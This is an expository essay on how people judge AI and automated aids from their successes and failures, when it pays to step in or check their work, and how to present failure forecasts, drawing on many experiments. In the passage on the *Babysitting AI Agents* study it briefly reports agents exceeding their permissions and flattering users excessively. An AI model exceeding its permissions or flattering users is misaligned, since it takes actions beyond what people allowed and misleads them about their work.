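People draw stronger conclusions from an AI's failure when the problem is one that humans find easy. In the main experiment in *Human Learning about AI*, participants predicted whether ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would solve a maths problem, learned whether the same solver had succeeded on a different problem, and then revised the prediction. Failures on easy problems lowered their estimates more than failures on hard ones, and successes on hard problems raised them more than successes on easy ones. This is a sensible way to judge a person, but it was a mistake with this version of ChatGPT, which solved 82% of the problems and did no better on those that people found easy.

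Longer experience did not fully correct the mistake. In a second experiment, 117 participants made 60 choices between a human and an AI and saw the result of each. The humans were right on 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI was right on 66% of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 55% of participants found the best policy, and 34% ended up choosing the AI for both kinds of problem. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 73% found the best policy and 15% ended up choosing the AI for both.

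A field experiment with a parenting chatbot found a similar reaction to strange mistakes. About 900 current or expecting parents read real conversations in which the chatbot had given a useless answer. Some saw answers that were close to the question, such as advice on where to install a car seat when a parent had asked which brand to buy. The rest saw answers that were further off, which other parents had rated as equally useless. The stranger answers lowered beliefs about the chatbot's performance by 80% more than the closer ones did. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen the stranger answers chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the others. Both groups were judging the same chatbot, so at least one of them misjudged its quality.

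A failure on an easy case is a warning if the aid used to handle such cases well. If an aid has read hundreds of clean, printed invoices without a mistake and then misreads two in a morning, a fault is more likely than bad luck. The significance of a failure depends on how surprising it is given the aid's record, and the supplier can help users judge this by reporting separate success rates for different kinds of case.

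### Streaks

People sometimes see patterns in runs of success or failure that arose by chance. Expecting such a run to continue is called the hot-hand fallacy, and expecting it to reverse is called the gambler's fallacy. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) tested for both in a study of 900 people and analysed data from 810 of them. Each participant saw 24 sequences of eight successes and failures and decided whether to count on the next outcome being a success. All participants saw the same sequences, but the researchers attributed them to an AI predicting share prices, a person doing the same, or rolls of a die.

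Participants responded strongly to the number of successes. For the AI, they were 56 percentage points more likely to count on a success after a sequence of mostly successes than after the same sequence with successes and failures swapped. The difference was 61 points for human forecasters and 30 for dice. The order of the results mattered much less. When the successes came late in the sequence instead of early, participants were about 14 points less likely to count on another success from the dice, but order made almost no difference on average for the AI or the humans. In a more detailed analysis, participants showed a slight tendency to expect a reversal from the AI too.

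The streak fallacies therefore look weaker for AI than for dice. People roughly attended to the total and ignored the order, as they should if the AI's success rate is constant. The experiment can't show whether they gave the total the right weight, because Herold and colleagues did not compare the answers with the forecasters' true success rates. Each sequence also contained at least two failures in eight, so the experiment doesn't show how people react when a very reliable aid fails twice in a row.

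Such a run can easily happen by chance. If cases are independent and the aid is right 95% of the time, about 4% of batches of 20 cases will contain two failures in a row. A user who processes 20 batches has about a 60% chance of seeing this at least once. But a run deserves more weight if the aid's failures tend to cluster, as they did for the coding agent whose edits succeeded much less often after a failed one. It also deserves more weight if it starts just after an update or a change in the type of case, because the user then has another reason to suspect a fault.

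### Described and experienced risks

A user can learn about a 5% risk of failure by reading the figure or by using the system, and the risk may feel different in each case. One reason is that more than a third of new users would see no failures in their first 20 cases. Anyone who relied only on that experience would expect no failures. If the forecast is given as much weight as 40 observed cases, 20 straight successes should raise the estimated success rate only from 95% to about 97%.

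*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) reports a related difference among 73 experienced users of AI agents. Participants read about failures, such as an agent exceeding its permissions or running on without making progress, and said whether the same thing had happened to them. On a five-point scale, they rated failures they had experienced 0.6 points less serious than those they only considered plausible. They were also about 0.9 points more willing to keep delegating after a type of failure they had experienced. The researchers connect this to the description–experience gap, a finding from research on gambles that people can give a risk more weight when they read about it than when they learn about it from experience.

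The lower ratings from participants who had experienced a failure are only loosely related to how people revise a forecast, because participants rated how serious a failure was, not how likely. People who had experienced a failure may have had a mild version of it or learned how to fix it, so their lower ratings could be reasonable. The ratings could also be lower because people whose agents had caused real damage stopped using them and never joined the study.

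Memory is a poor record of failures. When Mittal and colleagues asked participants to recall a time when an agent had let them down, only about half described a specific failure of the kind under study. None of them mentioned excessive flattery, although 13 of the 16 people who later read about it said they had experienced it. A user revising a forecast therefore needs a tally, because the formula uses the number of all failures, not just the memorable ones.

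Users should give extra weight to their own experience if their cases differ from those the supplier tested, and to the supplier's description if it reports a change they have had no chance to see. Suppose the supplier announces that last night's update cut the success rate from 95% to 90%, but a user's ten cases this morning all went well. An aid that is right 90% of the time gets ten in a row right about 35% of the time, so the user should still believe the announcement.

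## Deciding when to intervene

Once users have an estimate of how often a system will fail, they have to decide whether to let it continue. That decision depends on the chance of failure, how much harm a failure would do, and how much effort it would take to prevent one.

### The intervention threshold

Suppose a system fails on a case with probability q, and a failure causes a loss of L. Letting the system handle the case then causes an average loss of qL. If taking over causes a loss of c and always prevents the failure, the user should take over when qL is greater than c. This happens when q is above c/L, the intervention threshold.

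In the 20-case example, suppose each failure costs 100 and handling a case by hand costs 10. The threshold is 10/100, or 10%. The aid fails on 5% of cases, so the expected loss per case is 5, which is less than the cost of handling it by hand. The user should therefore leave the cases to the aid.

The 10% threshold for taking over applies to one case at a time, not to the 64% chance of at least one failure in the batch. A user who compared the two would take over all 20 cases at a cost of 200, which would prevent one failure on average and save only 100. Many people underestimate cumulative risk, but that error would do no harm here, because someone who put the batch's risk at 5% would correctly leave it alone.

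If the user also fails on a share h of the cases they take over, stepping in reduces the expected loss by only (q − h)L, so the threshold rises to h + c/L. For a user who gets 3% of cases wrong, with c/L at 10%, the threshold is 13%.

Checking the aid's answer often costs less than doing the case by hand. Suppose a check costs 2 and reveals every failure, and each repair costs 10. With a 5% failure rate, the average cost is 2.5 per case, less than the expected loss of 5 without checking, so the user should check every case. But if checks reveal fewer than about 44% of the failures, they cost more than they save.

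Knowing which cases are risky can save more than knowing the average failure rate. In an earlier example, the aid was certain to get 15 cases right and had a 20% chance of failing on each of the other five. Its average failure rate is still 5%, and leaving it alone still costs 100 per batch. But a user who can identify the five hard cases should take them over, because 20% is above the threshold. Taking over those five cases costs 50 and prevents all the expected failures.

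Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, tested whether people can learn where a system needs help. They built a simulated self-driving car that drove well in three lanes and badly in the leftmost one. The 160 participants watched five short recordings of the car, then looked at pairs of paused scenes and chose the scene in each pair where they would take the wheel. Participants chose the scene where the car was about to drive badly more often if they had seen recordings from which a computer model could learn to predict the car's actions well, rather than less informative ones. Because participants had to choose one scene from each pair, the experiment shows that they could rank the risks, but not that they would step in at the right level of risk.

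New results can also move the estimated failure rate across the threshold. If the aid fails in two of five cases, a user who gives the forecast the weight of 40 past cases should estimate a failure rate of about 9% and still leave the aid alone. A user who gives the forecast the weight of only 10 past cases should estimate 17% and take over.

### When one failure ruins the run

The answer changes if the 20 cases are linked steps and one failure ruins all of them. If each step has an independent 5% risk of failure, the chance of ruin is 64%. If a ruined run costs 2,000, or 100 per step, the expected loss is about 1,280, so it is well worth spending 200 to do every step by hand. Doing so is worthwhile whenever a ruined run costs more than about 312, because 64% of 312 is 200.

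Someone who considers each step of a 20-step run separately can miss that taking over the whole run is worthwhile. If a ruined run costs 400, taking over one step raises the chance of a perfect run only from 35.8% to 37.7%. That is worth about 7.5, less than the 10 it costs. Taking over all 20 steps is worth about 257 and costs 200. Each additional step the user takes over is worth more than the one before, because fewer steps remain that could spoil the result. A user planning such a run should therefore compare taking over every step with taking over none.

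The decision also depends on whether failures cluster. The aid in the faulty-update example had a 44% chance of at least one failure in 20 cases. If a ruined run costs 400, the expected loss is about 176, so the user should let this aid run. If an aid has the same 95% average but its failures are independent, the expected loss is 257 and the user should not let it run.

### How often to check

For long tasks, users can also stop at intervals to check the work. Frequent checks take time, but a mistake can spoil more work if the checks are far apart.

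Suppose the user checks after every n cases. Each check costs c, the system fails on each case with probability q, and a failure spoils every case from that point until the next check. Redoing a spoiled case costs w. The chance of a failure between two checks is roughly nq, and a failure spoils about half the interval on average, or n/2 cases. The expected cost per interval is therefore c + nq × (n/2) × w. Dividing by n gives the cost per case:

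c/n + qwn/2

The cost of checking falls as n grows and the cost of redoing work rises. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives the best interval:

n = √(2c/(qw))

If a check costs 1, the failure rate is 5% and redoing a case costs 5, this gives √8, or about 3 cases. Calculating the exact costs without the two approximations gives the same answer.

| Cases between checks | Expected cost per 100 cases |
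|---|---|
| 1 | 125 |
| 2 | 87 |
| 3 | 82 |
| 4 | 84 |
| 5 | 90 |
| 10 | 129 |
| 20 | 200 |

The user doesn't need to find the best interval exactly, since any interval from 2 to 5 cases costs at most about 10% more than the minimum. For the same reason, a modest error in the forecast matters little. If the true failure rate is 7% instead of 5%, the best interval falls only from 2.8 cases to 2.4. The best interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the failure rate, so the rate has to fall by three-quarters before the interval doubles.

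The formula assumes a long task with a constant, independent failure rate that is low enough for failures to be rare between checks. It also assumes that checks catch every failure, that each check costs the same however much work it covers, and that repeated work is correct. It doesn't apply to separate invoices, where a mistake in one doesn't affect the others. The user should check an invoice whenever the expected saving exceeds the cost of the check.

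### Testing scheduled checks

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) built a more detailed model for AI agents. They first watched eight people use existing agents for tasks such as booking travel and processing invoices. When the final result was wrong, participants usually looked through the steps from the beginning until they found the first error. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end to check.

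The model adds up the expected time for these stages and works backwards from the last step to find the fastest schedule of checks. Unlike the square-root formula, it includes the time to search for an error and allows each step to have its own success rate. In one example, an agent has five steps with success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Once the user has confirmed the first step, the model schedules checks after the second, third and fifth.

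Zhou and colleagues then compared their schedule with a single check at the end. Forty-eight people from a university supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images or played a cooking game. The tasks had 8, 12 and 16 steps, with success rates per step of 87.5%, 91% and 93%. Multiplied across the steps, these rates gave each agent about a one-in-three chance of completing its task without an error. The software used the rates to time the checks, so participants did not have to interpret a forecast.

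Scheduled checks cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229. Nearly all of the gain came from tasks with early errors, which took about 29% less time. Tasks with an error in the middle took about 2% less time, and those with a late error took 4.5% more, because little work remained after the error and the earlier checks had found nothing. Participants spent more time on checks in total but 38% less on each one, since they only had to review the latest steps. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the scheduled checks and seven preferred to check only at the end.

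The time saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Six of each participant's seven runs contained an error, but at these success rates about a third of runs should have none, and extra checks only add time to those runs. The model also accounts only for time, so it would schedule the same checks whether a mistake put the wrong stapler in a shopping cart or sent a confidential email to the wrong person. Participants, however, wanted more checks on important tasks and fewer on tasks that seemed easy. Some were frustrated when the agent made mistakes on the shopping task, which many participants considered trivial.

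### A risk forecast for a whole flight route

The closest experiment to showing people a cumulative risk and asking them to act on it comes from aviation. Parmar and Thomas (2020), in *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, gave participants the chance that an aircraft would come within 20 nautical miles of a dangerous storm at least once in the next 45 minutes. This was a forecast of a weather hazard, not an AI failure. Storms move together, so multiplying separate chances would not give the correct risk, and pilots have little time for arithmetic.

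Parmar and Thomas recruited 343 students and analysed data from 324. All participants saw radar images of real storms with a planned route drawn on top. In some trials they judged whether one route was safe, and in others they chose the safer of two. They then rated their confidence. They made 20 training decisions with immediate feedback, then 40 more that followed each of ten storms through four stages. In these later trials, they saw the outcomes only after the fourth stage.

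One group saw only the radar images. The other three also saw a percentage risk beside each route, and the accuracy of these forecasts differed by group. The least accurate forecasts matched what meteorologists could achieve at the time, and the most accurate were far better. Parmar and Thomas did not tell participants how accurate the forecasts were.

They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

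| Support | Brier score of the forecasts | Brier score of participants' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Radar only | – | 0.24 |
| Baseline forecast | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Moderate forecast | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| High-accuracy forecast | 0.04 | 0.14 |

With more accurate forecasts, participants were better at telling safe routes from dangerous ones, and their confidence matched the outcomes more closely. They also improved with practice. But every group that had forecasts would have scored better by repeating the displayed percentage. One likely reason is that participants mixed it with their own reading of the radar, which was not much use, since the group with radar alone scored about as well as someone who always says 50%.

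The displayed percentages may also have been too close to 50%. Parmar and Thomas generated them from the known outcomes to reach a chosen Brier score, and describe the moderate forecasts as averaging 70% on dangerous routes. Half the routes were dangerous, so calibrated forecasts with the same Brier score would have averaged 82% on those routes. If the 70% figure is right, participants had good reason to learn that a route with a high percentage was even more likely to be dangerous than the percentage indicated.

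Trust was only loosely related to accuracy. It averaged 4.0 with the baseline forecast and 4.6 with each of the two better ones, although one was much more accurate than the other. Parmar and Thomas suspect that the questionnaire, written for automated systems in general, did not suit a tool that displays probabilities.

The experiment shows that people can use a cumulative risk after some practice. It doesn't show that this format works better than another, because no group saw the same information as a risk per minute or per stretch of route. It also can't show whether people chose a sensible threshold for turning away, because the task assigned no penalty to a detour or to flying near a storm, and so there was no correct threshold.

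### Following a forecast that is sometimes wrong

In *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, Short (2026) told participants to close a school if at least six inches of snow would fall and keep it open otherwise. An automated forecaster predicted the number of inches, and participants learned the actual snowfall after each decision. Following the forecaster would have led to the right decision 70% of the time for some participants and 90% for others, but Short didn't tell them these rates. Short ran two experiments, with 208 and 163 students. Each student made 20 decisions, ten of them with extra weather data.

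Participants followed the 90% forecaster about 90% of the time. They followed the 70% forecaster almost as often, in about 85% of decisions in the first experiment and 82% in the second. Participants were less accurate than the 90% forecaster alone. They were generally about as accurate as the 70% forecaster alone, although in the first experiment they did worse when they had the extra data.

Participants' memory of the forecaster's errors shows a similar pattern. Those whose forecaster was 70% accurate recalled an error rate of about 32%, close to the true 30%. Those whose forecaster was 90% accurate overestimated its error rate, recalling 16% in the first experiment and 18% in the second, when the true rate was 10%.

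Short concludes that people relied too much on the 70% forecaster, reasoning that reliance should match reliability. That standard is questionable. If a user can't tell which forecasts are wrong, always following a 70% forecaster gives 70% correct decisions, while following it a random 70% of the time and doing the opposite otherwise gives 58%. By this reasoning, 85% reliance is too low unless the user can spot the errors.

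Participants seemed to have some idea of where the errors were. They followed the forecaster less when it predicted close to six inches, where a small error would change the decision. In the first experiment, all of the errors that mattered came with predictions between four and seven inches. Of every ten predictions the 70% forecaster made, seven fell in this range and four of those were right, so a user with no other information would still have done better to agree with it on these.

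In the second experiment, the extra data matched the actual snowfall instead of the forecast, so a careful reader could have caught the errors. Participants who had this data said they liked it, though several found the symbols confusing. They followed the forecaster less often but were no more accurate. An explanation that makes people more sceptical is useful only if it leads them to doubt the forecasts that are wrong.

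### Probability matching

Probability matching means choosing an option about as often as it turns out to be right. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that about 90% of participants responded to alarms at roughly the rate they expected them to be true, so a participant who expected 60% of alarms to be true answered about 60% of them. The other 10% or so used an all-or-none strategy.

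The intervention threshold instead implies that if all alarms are equally likely to be true, the user should answer either all of them or none. The table shows the average cost per alarm when a missed failure costs 100 and a response costs 10, as in the 20-case example.

| Share of alarms that are true | Answer every alarm | Answer none | Match at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 5 | 5.25 |
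| 20% | 10 | 20 | 18 |
| 60% | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| 90% | 10 | 90 | 18 |

Matching does almost no harm when few alarms are true, but it triples the losses when 60% are. A person who matches treats a false alarm and a missed failure as equally bad, and even if they were, matching would not be the best policy. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* describes a standard laboratory task in which one of two buttons pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%. As with the 70% snow forecaster, someone who matches wins only 58% of the time, while someone who always presses the better button wins 70%. Some people "over-match", pressing the better button more than 70% of the time but not always, and they win between 58% and 70% of the time.

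The loss of accuracy can be larger when people have less time to work out their own answer. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) gives an example of a user who considers an aid's advice, accepts it half the time, and otherwise has to solve the problem in the time left. The user gets only 40% of those remaining problems right. Overall accuracy is 55%, which implies that the aid was right 70% of the time and that accepting all of its advice would have been more accurate.

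Probability matching may come partly from a reasonable wish to learn. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* attributes it mainly to people trying out the less rewarding option and giving extra weight to recent results. Exploring in this way is wasteful when the odds never change, as in most laboratory tasks. Users of an AI aid have more reason to explore, because updates can change how often the aid fails and people are slow to notice a decline. Occasional spot checks can therefore be worthwhile even when the risk is below the threshold.

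A response rate equal to the share of true alarms also doesn't prove that someone is making a mistake. If 60% of alarms are true and a person answers exactly those, the average cost is 6 per alarm, less than if they answered all of them. The table instead assumes that people choose at random which alarms to answer. Anyone with useful information about individual alarms should apply the threshold to each one, and someone too busy to answer every alarm should start with the riskiest.

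Matching can also make sense when people compete. *Competitive Search with a Faulty Satnav (GPS) (2026)* analyses a contest in which many searchers receive the same unreliable directions to a prize. If everyone follows directions that are right 70% of the time, a searcher who goes the other way has no rivals there. With very many searchers, the stable outcome is that they follow the directions 70% of the time, because then neither choice gives a better chance of winning. This reason for matching doesn't apply to a person deciding whether to check an AI's invoices, because they have no such rivals.

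### What prompts people to step in

Supervisors often have no probability to compare with a threshold, so they must judge from what the system is doing. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, studied this with 27 people supervising a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Everyone watched the same four recorded runs and could step in once per run by marking a place for the robot to go. The researchers then simulated what the robot would have done next.

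Participants mostly stepped in when the robot stopped, came close to an obstacle or went back over ground it had already covered. One described waiting 10 to 20 seconds after the robot got stuck, because it sometimes freed itself in that time. People with more experience gave the robot longer to recover than the 11 novices did.

Intervening earlier did not lead to better results. When novices stepped in, the robot explored no more ground on average than it would have alone, and some of their instructions made it do worse. Intermediate and experienced operators improved on the robot's own performance overall. In one of the four runs, however, the robot did better without help because it worked well until it chose the wrong tunnel near the end. Few participants waited long enough to correct that choice. Only five participants were experienced, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

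Novices had poor results but were about as confident in their decisions as the experienced operators. They rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 for the experienced operators and 4.2 for the intermediate group. In the threshold formula, these novices had a high h, the chance that the person who takes over will fail too, and they can't learn this from a forecast of the robot's failures.

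*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of timing a robot's requests for help, using a real four-legged robot outdoors. Twenty people, mostly novices, each supervised the robot for three ten-minute sessions while also checking labels on photographs. In one session they received no alerts. In another, they received an alert whenever the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had covered no new ground for 10 seconds. In the third, a program trained on past missions sent an alert when the robot was unlikely to make progress alone and a person could probably help. Most participants said they would prefer the robot to ask for help.

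| Type of alert | Area explored | Alerts per session | Alerts followed by useful help | Workload (higher is worse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 569 m² | – | – | 51.5 |
| Fixed rule | 596 m² | 17.0 | 47% | 43.8 |
| Trained program | 678 m² | 10.7 | 63% | 39.5 |

The trained program sent fewer alerts, yet the robot explored more ground and operators reported less workload. The program followed the logic of the intervention threshold more closely than the fixed rule did, because it accounted for how much a person could improve the outcome as well as whether the robot was in trouble. In a separate simulation, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 situations with and without human help and found that help added about 7.7 m² of explored ground on average. Designers need this kind of comparison to estimate how much loss an intervention prevents, because calling an operator who can't help is a waste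 even when the robot is certain to fail.

Without alerts, participants again watched for the robot stopping, slowing down or returning to areas it had already covered, and they found this hard to do while checking photographs. They valued alerts most when they were focused on the photographs. Although the trained program helped participants achieve more, they did not trust the robot significantly more with it than with the fixed rule or no alerts.

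## Choosing how to show the forecast

The best way to show a sound forecast depends on whether users mainly need to count successes, rate the system or decide when to step in, because a format that helps with one of these tasks can mislead people about another.

### Which quantity to show

For the AI aid with 20 independent cases, the supplier could write any of these sentences, and all of them would be true.

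| Quantity | Wording | Helps users to | May lead users to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-case probability | "Each case has a 95% chance of success." | Decide whether to check one case | Expect a 95% chance of a perfect run |
| Expected count | "On average, 19 of every 20 cases succeed." | Count successes | Expect exactly one failure in every batch |
| Cumulative risk | "There is a 64% chance of at least one failure in the next 20 cases." | Decide whether to supervise 20 linked steps | Expect about 13 failures |
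| Time to failure | "On average, the first failure comes on the 20th case." | Judge how often failures will interrupt the work | Trust the first 19 cases |

The average time to failure is 20 cases (1 divided by 0.05), but there is a 62% chance that the first failure comes sooner, because a few very long runs without a failure pull the average up. The median, 14 cases, is a safer guide to when the first failure will come, but people may not understand it.

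Cancer patients receive forecasts in much the same forms. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a systematic review, describes a 2003 study in which 26 people interpreted several of these forms. Eighteen understood remaining lifespan, and 16 understood absolute survival, the share of patients still alive after a given time. Only eight understood median survival, which people often seemed to mistake for an average. Two understood conditional survival, the chance that someone who has already survived for some time will survive longer.

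The study is small, but it suggests that suppliers should avoid showing the hazard, which is the closest counterpart to conditional survival. The chance of an unbroken run, which corresponds to absolute survival, looks more usable. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who design decision aids for patients, points out that the chance of an outcome at one future point is simple to present. For the AI aid, that could be "a 36% chance of no failures in 20 cases". A user with 5 or 40 cases would need a different figure, so the software should have the user enter the number of cases and then calculate the chance.

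For separate cases such as invoices, the expected count is the best figure to feature. The 64% cumulative risk could prompt users to take over needlessly. It also sounds alarming, so people would probably rate the same aid as less reliable. For linked steps, the cumulative risk is better, and the flight-route experiment by Parmar and Thomas suggests that people can learn to act on it.

### Success or failure

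Framing can affect medical choices. *Describing treatment effects to patients*, a review of 40 experiments, found that people were about one and a half times as likely to prefer surgery to other treatments when they read about survival instead of deaths.

Doctors seem to be as susceptible as patients to the way a risk is worded. *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (2011), an article from the American College of Physicians, describes a survey that asked doctors in Geneva and recent hospital patients to compare two drugs. Some read that 96% of patients survived with the new drug and 94% with the old one. Others read that 4% and 6% died, others that the new drug reduced deaths by a third, and a final group read all three descriptions. The wording biased both groups to a similar degree.

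ACP reports that the combined description led to the most accurate decisions. No calculation shows how much better 96% is than 94%, so "accurate" probably means close to the judgment of someone who has all the information. That standard favours the fullest description from the start. Still, a supplier loses little by writing "on average, 19 of every 20 cases succeed and one fails", which gives the same count and makes the rating less dependent on one wording.

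A supplier faces the same choice with graphs, which can show a falling survival curve or a rising failure curve. *Effect of Framing as Gain versus Loss on Understanding* (Armstrong, Schwartz and colleagues, 2002) tested the medical versions of these curves on 451 people awaiting jury duty in Philadelphia. Participants saw survival curves, mortality curves or both for an imaginary decision about preventive surgery, then answered questions about single points and differences between curves. Those who saw only survival curves answered more accurately than those who saw only mortality curves.

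A later systematic review, *Effect of different visual presentations on the comprehension of prognostic information*, puts that gap at 13% on average. It also describes a study of breast cancer forecasts with 1,461 participants that found no difference. Even in the first study, it is unclear whether showing both curves helped. Armstrong and colleagues report that people who saw both were significantly more accurate than those who saw only the mortality curve, but the review describes their advantage as slight and not significant. Survival curves are therefore a reasonable default, but the evidence for them is only modest.

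### Frequencies and percentages

Researchers disagree about whether people understand a frequency, such as "19 out of 20", better than the equivalent percentage, "95%". The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 2003 that frequencies are easier to understand and that a forecast must name its reference class, the group of cases that the number describes. *Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models* (Zukerman and Maruf, 2024) reports that later reviewers recommended giving both a percentage and a frequency.

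The case for frequencies is strongest when a user has to combine several numbers. For example, the cases flagged by the earlier monitor had only a 51% chance of being failures. In 400 cases, that monitor flags all 20 failures and 19 of the 380 correct cases. With these counts, a user only has to compare the 20 failures with the 39 flagged cases.

A single success rate needs no such combination, so the benefit may be smaller. Zukerman and Maruf tested this with 86 people who imagined living in a retirement village where an AI predicted their risk of heart disease. One format said the AI was "90% confident", and the other kept that percentage but added that the AI had been right about 180 of 200 similar residents. Participants considered the second format better in several respects, but their willingness to accept a prediction depended mainly on whether the confidence was 90% or 65%. The second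 format added both a frequency and a reference class, so the study can't show which addition people liked.

Two recent papers draw different conclusions from what appears to be the same experiment. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a skin cancer screening task by Cao and colleagues in which frequencies helped people adjust their reliance on an AI. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) calls the evidence for frequencies inconclusive, citing a 2024 paper by Cao and colleagues.

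Frequencies can also show how much evidence supports a forecast, which helps anyone who will revise it later. "38 of 40 past cases" and "380 of 400" are both 95%, but new failures should change the first estimate much more than the second. However, "19 out of 20" could describe a small past test, a long-run average or a promise about the next batch. A supplier can prevent this confusion by writing "the aid got 380 of 400 past cases right, so expect about 19 successes in your next 20, sometimes more and sometimes fewer".

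### Survival curves and the time axis

A survival curve shows the forecast for every time horizon at once, so it suits users whose tasks vary in length. It is less helpful for counting, because readers may mistake the curve's height for accuracy.

Even doctors often misread these curves. Rwandarwacu (2025), in *Clinicians' Interpretation and Preferences for Survival Data Visualisation*, asked 29 doctors and three medical students to interpret survival curves for two groups of patients and plots of mean residual life, which show how much longer, on average, people who have survived to a given point will live. Eighteen of the 32 (56%) read the survival curves correctly, and 14 (44%) read the mean-residual-life plots correctly. After a short lesson on the right interpretations, 26 (81%) read new examples of each correctly.

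Those scores came from an easy test, in which an answer was correct if it identified the group with better survival. Participants didn't have to read off a probability or estimate how many patients would live. The study also had no comparison group without the lesson, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Participants preferred the familiar survival curve. For their own use, 59% ranked it first, while 6% ranked the mean-residual-life plot first. For explaining results to patients, 53% ranked the curve first and 9% the plot.

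For the AI aid, a mean-residual-life plot would be a flat line at 20 cases, because the hazard is constant. This could help a user who thinks an aid with 15 straight successes is "due" for a mistake. But the average depends on the longest runs, and a supplier who tests only batches of 20 doesn't know how long those are. Rwandarwacu describes the same problem in medicine, where statisticians have to extrapolate because many patients outlive the study.

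Readers of survival curves also tend to overlook how much time the graph covers. In *What's Time Got to Do with It?* (2005), Zikmund-Fisher, Fagerlin and Ubel gave 864 internet users survival graphs for an imaginary disease, covering either five or 15 years. Participants knew that the risks were constant over time. According to an earlier summary of the experiment, *Viewers of Survival Graphs Often Ignore Time Axis Labels* (2004), people thought a one-percentage-point difference in yearly risk between two treatments mattered much more when the graph covered 15 years.

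They also rated the disease as about equally serious in two graphs that looked alike, although the risk of death without treatment was 20.9% in the five-year graph and 7.5% in the 15-year graph. If these are yearly risks, the graphs look alike because about 31% of untreated patients survive to the end of each.

The same thing could happen with AI forecasts. An aid with a 5% hazard over 20 cases and an aid with a 1% hazard over 100 cases produce almost identical curves, ending at 36% and 37%. A reader who looked only at the shape would rate the two aids equally, even though the first fails five times as often. Suppliers should therefore draw the curves for competing systems over the same number of cases and print that number beside the end of each curve.

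Asking people which graph they like isn't enough to choose one, because a person can like a graph that they misread. Preferences also varied between two studies, though the studies offered different alternatives. In *Communicating projected survival with treatments for chronic kidney disease*, patients chose the pie chart as their favourite most often (36%) and the survival curve least often (12%). In *Discussing life expectancy with surgical patients*, 53% ranked the survival curve first among four graphs.

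### Dots, colours and words

A dot display shows the range of possible outcomes as a set of equally likely dots. For the AI aid, 50 dots could each stand for one possible batch of 20 cases. Eighteen dots would sit above "no failures", 19 above "one", nine above "two" and four above "three or more". A user who can tolerate one failure but not two could find the risk by counting the last 13 dots, which make up 26% of the total. Using 50 dots instead of 20 makes users less likely to mistake a dot for a case.

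Researchers have tested how such displays affect decisions as well as comprehension. Markus and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Fernandes and colleagues on bus arrival times. According to the paper's title, dot displays and cumulative curves improve transit decisions. A cumulative curve shows the chance that the bus has arrived by each moment, much as a failure curve shows the chance that an AI aid has failed by then. People catching a bus and people supervising an AI must both choose when to act, and can lose by acting too early or too late. However, Markus and colleagues mention that critics have found some graphics in this kind of research too complex.

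Traffic lights are much simpler, but they hide differences that can matter. Markus and colleagues compared them with decimals in a study of 104 people, about half of them students, who answered customer emails about Wi-Fi adapters. For each of ten emails, an AI ranked eight ready-made replies. Participants knew the AI's first choice was right 80% of the time. One group saw a decimal score beside each reply, and the other saw a coloured light.

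Overall, people chose the right reply 92% of the time with decimals and 91% with lights. The format mattered more on the two emails where the AI ranked the right reply second.

| Scores of the first and second replies | Lights | Correct with decimals | Correct with lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 96% | 84% |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Both yellow | 66% | 88% |

The red light probably steered some people away from the right reply, while two yellow lights may have encouraged them to compare the replies for themselves. People using the lights also did worse on one email that the AI had ranked correctly, and the researchers can't explain why. The emails differed in difficulty and came in a fixed order, so the study doesn't show that either format is better. The simpler display also didn't significantly reduce people's workload.

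Showing a failure forecast as a colour helps people act quickly, but it means the designer, not the user, sets the level of risk at which to step in. If green means a success rate above 90%, the aid in the example is green for everyone, including a user who should step in at a 2% risk of failure. The colour also doesn't help people count expected failures, because success rates of 91% and 99% look the same.

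Words are even vaguer. When the surgical patients interpreted eight verbal descriptions of their chance of being alive in ten years, they took both "almost certain" and "good" to mean about 75% on average. Individual answers for "almost certain" ranged from 12% to 100%.

### How much detail to add

A forecast can also show how uncertain it is. Rollwagen and colleagues tested this with 12 ward managers and four nurses at a hospital, using a program that predicted staff absences and how much care patients would need. A dark line showed the most likely value for each day, and a lighter band around it showed the range of other plausible values, which was wider when the forecast was less certain. One version also compared past forecasts with what had happened.

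The researchers scored the answers from 0 to 1, with deductions for missing the right days and for naming wrong ones.

| Question | Line only | Line and band | Band and past results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which days need action? | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| When is care demand lowest? | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| When are absences highest? | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| When is the demand forecast least uncertain? | – | 0.38 | 0.28 |
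| When is the absence forecast most uncertain? | – | 0.31 | 0.50 |

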